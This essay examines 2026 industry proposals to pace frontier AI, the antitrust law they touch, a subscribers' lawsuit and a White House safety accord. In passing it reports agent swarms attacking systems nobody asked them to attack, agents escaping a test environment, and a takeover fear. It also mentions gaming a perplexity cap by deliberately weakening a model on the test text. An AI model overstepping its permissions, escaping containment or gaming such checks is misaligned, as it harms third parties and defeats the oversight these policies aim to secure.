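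### The September call and Meta's refusal

By June, Anthropic's research institute had written that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. They mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

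On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. First, progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

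Amodei wanted outsiders to confirm that companies were pacing, but he did not ask them to stop all training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

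Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the plan the same day. Their support committed them to little, because the second step still needed agreed limits and, according to Amodei, help from the government.

Mark Zuckerberg refused to join calls for an industry-wide slowdown. In a post reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every lab already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely. Companies faced "significant liability" for harm, he wrote, and Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without first asking its rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competing AI companies, had said that they should "run as fast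 as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Zuckerberg's argument works best for ordinary harms. If a faulty agent empties a customer's bank account, Meta can pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. But no company can pay more than it is worth, and a catastrophe might cost far more than that.

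Meta also had less to gain from a common slowdown than the leaders did, because it had only just returned to contention and would stay behind if every company slowed equally. It could catch up if only the leaders slowed down. Zuckerberg may well have believed what he wrote, but he also had a commercial reason to write it.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal either. But Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, defended regulation and called the industry's new concern for safety responsible. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubted that a cartel would form at all, because cutthroat competition seems to come naturally to technology executives.

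### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all American subscribers to those services. They accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Meta and Microsoft are not defendants.

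The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding among themselves to hold back. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Companies have strong legal protection when they lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors.

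The alleged harm is slower improvement rather than higher prices. In Amodei's example from February, a developer spends $50 billion on training and $50 billion on serving customers, and makes $50 billion in profit. If it and its rivals all agreed to halve their training spending, each would make $75 billion that year without raising prices, but subscribers would get a worse model the following year than they would have otherwise. A developer that cut its training alone would risk losing customers. An agreement to slow down could therefore raise profits even for companies that cared nothing about safety, which is a good reason to examine any such agreement closely.

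### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are usually illegal "per se", and companies cannot defend them by explaining why they made them.

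A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit coordination on prices as "not in itself unlawful". *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) then made it harder to sue over such behaviour. The plaintiffs, who were also subscribers, in this case to telephone and internet services, argued that the regional telephone companies must have had an agreement because none had entered another's territory. The Court ruled that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct is not enough if each company could have had its own reasons for it.

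The table applies these rules to three ways of slowing down.

| What developers do | Is there an agreement? | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several sign a pause | Yes | High |
| One publicly offers to pause if others do | Not unless rivals accept | Low at first, higher once they accept |
| One pauses and another follows | Not if each decides for itself | Low |

A signed pause carries the most legal risk because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. But Felstead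 says judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe for people who never bought the product.

Judges have some reason to be suspicious of companies that cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers had agreed to develop the equipment together and share their patents, so none could gain by being first. They settled the case without a trial. AI developers who agreed on common safety standards might likewise be agreeing, in effect, not to exceed them.

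A public offer is harder to classify. Anthropic's statement in June was not an agreement, since nobody had accepted it. But the Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even without speaking to each other. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against an invitation that nobody accepts, under a separate law. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival, and Valassis settled.

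The subscribers' suit is closest to this second case, because Amodei made a proposal and three rivals welcomed it within a day. But companies can support a plan to negotiate limits without accepting one, which makes the suit harder to win. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with evidence that the companies had privately agreed how much each would slow down, or that each had promised to wait for the others.

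Following a rival's pause is the safest course legally, and it is also how firms restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic had delayed a training run and decided for its own reasons to delay one too, *Twombly* would protect it. But in the experiments with three or more firms, the firms rarely held back without talking to each other. Although private conversation helped them hold back, it would be strong evidence of an agreement between real competitors.

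Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme meant to fall between a signed pause and a silent one. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone found a remedy. In one version, each developer would sign a contract only with an independent auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a contract between rivals, but one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. In a longer paper from 2025, Felstead found that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Penalties and checks would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

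### Changing the law

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) set out several ways to reduce the legal risk of such talks. An existing law requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and reduces the damages companies might have to pay, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow temporary restrictions linked to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats.

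The Justice Department and the FTC could act faster by issuing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Most of the antitrust experts who answered in *AI & Antitrust*, a November 2026 article by the US Chamber of Commerce, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

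Guidance would help companies that mainly fear the federal government. It would not have prevented the subscribers' suit, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials think. Companies that lose such a suit pay three times the damages. Guidance, the experts' preferred solution, therefore makes sense for sharing safety tests, which is fairly easy to defend, but would leave a joint pause almost as risky as before.

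A law requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability would remove most of the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also bind companies such as Meta that did not want to join.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

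- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including the risk that they help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

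The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies had already taken or promised some of the agreed measures.

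Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he had repeated his opposition to a slowdown days earlier. He and Huang could sign the accord because it does not limit the speed of development, which is also why it leaves the race unchanged in Gan's model. All the main American developers could therefore agree on audits, but they could not agree on how fast to develop AI.

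The audits could still make individual models safer, but they would do less to help companies trust one another, because the auditor reports to the developer's own board. If Google's auditor found that Google was training a much stronger model than anyone expected, nothing in the reported terms would require Google to tell Anthropic or the public. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed are more promising for this, since their job would include checking a company's commitments about pacing and reporting incidents.

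The day before the signing, OpenAI made the more costly decision to halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Fortune had reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped from a test environment. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on television. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

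### Six weeks and a proposed ceiling

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better protection for the files that contain its models and more time to work on the models' behaviour.

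Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival that kept working at full speed, a six-week delay would halve its lead. Its lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei put at no more than 6 to 12 months, would shrink by roughly an eighth to a quarter.

The delay may postpone the danger itself by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Such a large gap is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continued and the rest of the industry did not stop. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but even if it were five times too low, the delay would postpone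 those capabilities by only about two weeks.

Other measures in the essay could matter more if they last. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

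Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, restrict how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the most capable models. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

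On the same day, Altman and Brockman made their own proposal, under which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

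Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. A limit could therefore set a perplexity that no developer's model may go below until the developer has shown that its safeguards work.

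A single number would make coordination easier, much as a price does. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. If perplexity were limited, developers would do more reinforcement learning instead. A company could also stay within the limit by deliberately making a model bad at predicting the text used in the test.

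Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that such openness can help rivals restrain themselves, provided the figures track what the models can do. The exchange was more specific than the endorsements in September because the two companies were now discussing what to measure. They had not agreed on a limit, and in court, a private agreement on one would be hard to distinguish from a signed pause.

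### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would mainly burden its competitors. Karpf (2026) raises a related concern from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and wants regulation, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

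Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Amodei replied that the company had supported the exemption for smaller firms in California's frontier AI law and had proposed an early version of that exemption. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The exemption handles the paperwork burden fairly well. If audits and evaluators cost $100 million a year, that would equal 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's computing bill for 2026, but a fifth of the total funding of a start-up that has raised $500 million. A revenue threshold would spare the start-up, even if it later raised billions from investors before selling much. But a richly funded company with few customers could also build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and face lighter rules.

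A limit on the rate of AI progress can protect the leading companies, while a ceiling on capability weakens them unless only they can afford to prove that their safeguards are adequate. Suppose the leader scores 120 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 100. If a rule lets each company improve by at most 10 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule stops everyone at 130 until they have adequate safeguards, the follower can catch up while the leader waits.

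Amodei's September plan called for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and OpenAI's plan called for a ceiling. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that they would not lose by cooperating, but a critic could fairly read the phrase as a promise to keep the current order. Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against that reading, since it gave rivals time to catch up.

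Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that some market power may be useful in AI because it rewards innovation, which the price war in Bertrand's model would not. Profits could also help with safety by making delays easier to bear. With $131 billion in hand, Anthropic can wait six weeks more easily than a company that needs a new model to pay next month's bills.

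The case against this view starts with the incentive to innovate. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because it already earns money from the old product. If a better model would raise the market's profit from $100 billion to $120 billion, a monopolist gains $20 billion by building it, while a newcomer that takes the whole market gains $120 billion. The expectation of market power can also make companies race harder, because a monopoly worth $120 billion is a bigger prize for those still competing to win it. A monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate may therefore not be an advantage, even when slower progress would be safer.

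Market power gives a developer money to spend on safety, but the developer needs some other reason to spend it, such as liability, regulation or fear of a disaster that would destroy its business. Boeing was part of a duopoly when it designed the 737 MAX, and it still saved money on tests.

### What the companies held back

Several companies did more than talk. The table lists the clearest cases in which they gave up time or a product.

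| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Release of its Muse agent, for several months | Safety and security |
| OpenAI | Training, for the second time, in September | Agents escaped from a test environment |
| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and behaviour |

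In all four cases, the company acted without making its decision conditional on a rival's. This supports Zuckerberg's earlier argument that each company could slow down by itself. But OpenAI's two decisions followed problems with its own models, and a company that holds back a faulty product may just be avoiding a bad launch. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because Amodei reported no such problem. However, the delay was short, and OpenAI responded the same day by proposing future limits rather than matching the delay.

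Delaying a release does not necessarily slow development, because the company can still use the model in its own research. Only the pauses in training directly delayed more capable models, and those are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, so at least someone outside the company could be able to check its claims. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want the same access at every other developer.

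No Chinese developer signed the accord. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but does not limit training. Trump saw little reason to go further while America was ahead, and said the race had no "second place".

There is no sign that any of this raised prices. In October Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of the price of one of OpenAI's models, which is hard to reconcile with a price-fixing agreement. The plaintiffs' theory is about quality, though, so the companies' spending on better models is more relevant. Anthropic's total computing commitments grew by almost $100 billion between its October and November filings. Some of that capacity will serve customers, but Anthropic would have had less reason to order so much if it expected its rivals to join it in a long slowdown.
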